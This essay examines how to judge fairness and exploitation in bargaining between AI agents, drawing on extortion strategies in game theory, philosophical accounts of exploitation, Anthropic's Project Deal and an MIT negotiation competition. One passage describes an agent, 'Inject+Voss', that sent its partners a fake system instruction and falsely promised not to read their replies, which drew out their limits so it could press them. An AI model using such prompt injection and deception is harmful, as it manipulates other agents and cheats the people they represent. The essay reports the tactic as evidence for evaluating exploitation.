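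Some partners make extortion unprofitable without planning to. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a 0 or 1. Against it, the extortioner earns 2.36 with an extortion factor of 3 and can't get above 2.67 with any factor. The extortioner would earn 3 by playing tit-for-tat from a cooperative start, so one that can learn has a reason to become fair. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that strategies that resist extortion, which it calls "unbending", can foster fairness and cooperation. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, refusing to give in may be less effective when the extortioner is also rewarded for competitiveness.

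People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired human players with computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. By the end, people cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Knowing that the opponent was a program may have mattered because there is little point in holding out against a fixed rule.

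### When an unequal share is unfair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. In harmful exploitation, the victim ends up worse off than before and worse off than they were entitled to be. In mutually beneficial exploitation, both sides gain, and most philosophers think the wrong lies in some kind of unfairness. An extorted partner also gains if mutual defection is the starting point, but judging whether its share is unfair requires a standard of fairness in addition to the payoffs.

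One traditional standard is the market price. John Locke gave the example of a ship in distress whose captain needs an anchor. If anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, a merchant who charges the captain 5,000 acts unjustly, even though the captain would rather pay than lose the ship. But Locke thought it fair to sell corn for more in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because everyone in the first town faces the higher price.

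The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed this idea in a 1996 book on exploitation. According to Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Wertheimer judges a transaction by the terms the two sides would have had in a hypothetical competitive market, regardless of how well off they are in other respects. On this view, a deal that benefits both sides is still exploitative if one of them did worse than such a market would have allowed.

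Applying this standard to the prisoner's dilemma means imagining a market for partners. If players could choose their partners freely, a cooperator facing a factor of 3 would leave for somebody who demanded a factor of 2, and competition would push the factor towards 1. Y's payoff of 1.91 would be unfair because Y would have earned 3 in that market. But if there were many cooperators and few extortioners, cooperators would compete for partners by accepting larger factors, and almost any division would count as fair under this standard.

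Kuyumcuoğlu cites a related objection by the philosopher Ruth Sample, who finds the standard conservative. Sample argues that Wertheimer doesn't explain why the market price should count as fair, or why other prices are exploitative. This is a serious objection to defining fairness in general by the market. The standard is still useful where a competitive price exists, because it can show that one side paid much more than others did for the same thing.

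The economist John Roemer proposed a different test, under which a group is exploited if its members would be better off withdrawing from the economy with a specified share of the economy's assets, and the people left behind would be worse off. The share depends on the kind of exploitation. In the test for feudal exploitation, members take only what they already own, while in the test for capitalist exploitation they take an equal share of all productive property.

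Suppose a group of cooperators always plays against a group of extortioners who use a factor of 3. If the cooperators withdrew and played among themselves, each would get 3 instead of 1.91. The extortioners would fall from 3.73 to 1, because two extortioners can each get three times the other's gain only if both gains are zero. The cooperators therefore count as exploited. If a single cooperator had nobody else to play and would get 1 by leaving, it would lose by withdrawing and so wouldn't count as exploited.

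The main objection to Roemer's test is that it can find exploitation between people who have nothing to do with each other. If one island is rich and another is poor, the poor islanders would gain by leaving with an equal share of all property and the rich would lose, even if the islands had never traded. Roemer also required the exploiting group to dominate the other, but comparing payoffs can't establish dominance. For agents in a game, an evaluator can at least check that the tested policy's gain depends on its partner's participation, as it clearly does in the example.

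### A stronger model on one side of the trade

In December 2025, language-model agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus market, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

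Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Both average differences are statistically significant, but Anthropic warns that completed trades aren't a random sample. If Opus was better at finding promising trades, the estimates may overstate its bargaining advantage.

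A higher price doesn't change the total benefit of a completed trade. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $10 and a buyer would pay up to $30. Their joint gain is

(30 − price) + (price − 10) = 20

The price doesn't affect the average gain, because any increase moves money from the buyer to the seller. At $20, each side gains $10. If the buyer's agent is Haiku instead of Opus and the price rises by $2.45, the seller gains $12.45 and the buyer $7.55. The average gain is still $10 and the buyer still benefits, but the buyer's share of the total gain has fallen from 50% to 38%.

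The joint gain does change when a trade falls through or the item goes to a different buyer. People with Opus completed about two more deals than with Haiku. Some of those deals may have created new gains, while others may only have replaced deals that somebody else would have made.

The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They and the other participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other) without knowing which model they had. The average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. These averages could hide unfairness in both directions, since ratings of 1 and 7 also average 4. But people showed no clear preference between their overall results either. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

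These results are good evidence of unequal skill but only weak evidence of exploitation. They show how much people were harmed by having Haiku instead of Opus, but not whether Opus took advantage of weak opponents in particular, because the price estimates average over all opponents. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the items may have differed. A better test would compare what Opus gets for the same item from each kind of buyer.

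Getting a better price through skill isn't necessarily unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence. Some of Opus's advantage may have come from ordinary tactics like this. It opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers showed interest, whereas Haiku opened at $40 and accepted $35.

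The comparison with chess is imperfect, because chess players choose to compete and can see who is winning. The employees with Haiku hadn't chosen a weaker agent and didn't know they had one. But the agents were assigned at random, so no trader had created the disadvantage. The case for exploitation would be much stronger if a shop gave its customers a weak agent and used a strong one to sell to them, because the shop would profit from a weakness it had caused.

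The size of the gap probably depends on the market. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers in retail negotiations paid about 2% more with a weaker agent than with one as capable as the seller's. Some losses come from mistakes by the buyer's own agent. In one negotiation, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a phone and the agent agreed to pay $900. The seller gained, but the price alone doesn't show that the seller caused the mistake.

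### Claiming value and creating it

A larger competition measured how much the agents gained together and how much each took. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025, published in *PNAS* in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came mainly from the instructions. The study covers 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with one another over the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

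For the chair, value claimed was the difference between the agreed price and the agent's best alternative, such as a known price at a used furniture store. For the contracts, value claimed was the agent's own points, and value created was both sides' points combined. Contracts have several terms, so each side can create value by giving way on the terms that matter less to it. Without a deal, each side got nothing for the chair or 500 points for a contract. The average agent earned 1,634 points in the employment negotiations and 1,900 in the rental ones.

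Vaccaro and colleagues rated the instructions for warmth and dominance. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to end without one. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but reached more deals and earned more overall. An evaluator who looked only at completed deals would therefore overrate dominance and underrate warmth.

In the chair negotiations, individual agents' deal rates ranged from 40% to 86%. Suppose each completed deal is worth $100 to the two sides combined. A ruthless agent that takes $60 per deal but closes only 40% of its deals averages $24 per negotiation, and its partners average $16. A softer agent that takes $40 and closes 86% averages about $34, and its partners average about $52. Both sides earn less with the ruthless agent, even though it takes a larger share of each deal.

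One agent, "The Art of the Deal", fit this pattern. It was instructed to use ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Aggression can succeed in other settings. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), specially built statistical agents gained more than people or language models did, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. Those games had several players and continued over time, so a rejected proposal may have done less harm than a failed negotiation did in the competition.

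"Inject+Voss", one of the agents that claimed the most value, is stronger evidence of exploitation than the prices in Project Deal, because its unfair method is visible in its messages. It sent its partners a message that looked like a system instruction, telling them to list their offers from opening to best and final, and falsely promised that it wouldn't see the answers. When a partner later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss pressed it to reconsider. A partner could still do better in such a deal than with its best alternative, but the deception had reduced its share.

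Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for partner satisfaction. But satisfaction isn't a reliable guide to exploitation. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It claimed a lot of value and left its partners satisfied. The satisfaction ratings came from language models, and in a separate check such ratings correlated only moderately with people's own (r = 0.58).

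A high return doesn't prove exploitation either. "NegoMate", the overall winner, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning privately about what its goals were, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and had the second most satisfied partners. At least part of its advantage came from making contracts more valuable to both sides.

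Whether warmth caused success is less certain, because the researchers didn't assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The agents also had no memory of earlier encounters, so the competition can't show whether partners would learn to avoid an exploitative agent.

### Each side's share of the joint gain

The useful measure in all these cases is an agent's share of the joint gain:

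share of agent i = (Rᵢ − dᵢ) / ((R₁ − d₁) + … + (Rₙ − dₙ))

As in the bargaining rules, dᵢ is what agent i gets without an agreement. The extorted partner's share of the joint gain is 0.91/3.64 = 25%. The evaluator should report the joint gain alongside the share, because half of a small gain can be worth less than a quarter of a large one. The share is undefined when negotiations fail, so the evaluator also has to report how often the agents reached a deal.

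To find a partner's share over many deals, the evaluator should add up the gains before dividing. If a partner gets $1 of a $2 gain and then $10 of a $100 gain, its average share is 30%, but it received only 11% of the total. The formula also fails when the joint gain is zero or negative. Suppose the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer who paid $900, and the seller would have accepted $700. The buyer lost $400 and the seller gained $200, yet the formula gives the buyer a share of 200% and the seller −100%. In these cases the evaluator should report the gains and losses in dollars.

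To calculate shares, an evaluator has to know what each side would have accepted. Simulated games and the MIT competition specify this in advance. For Project Deal, Anthropic had asked sellers for their minimum prices and buyers for what they would pay, so it could estimate shares, although people may not state their true limits.

Whether a share is fair depends on the standard. Suppose Locke's merchant would sell the anchor for anything above 80 pounds, and saving the ship is worth 10,000 pounds to the captain. At a price of 5,000 pounds, the merchant gets 49.6% of the joint gain and the captain 50.4%. Someone who favours equal shares would call this almost fair. At the market price of 100 pounds, which Locke considers just, the captain gets 99.8%.

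Equal shares are easiest to defend when both players have the same choices and payoffs, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so an extorted partner's 25% share there is good evidence of exploitation. A buyer's 38% share in a single sale is much weaker evidence, because buyers and sellers differ in what they bring to the deal and in their alternatives. The evaluator would also need to know the item's usual price and how the agents reached the price they agreed on.
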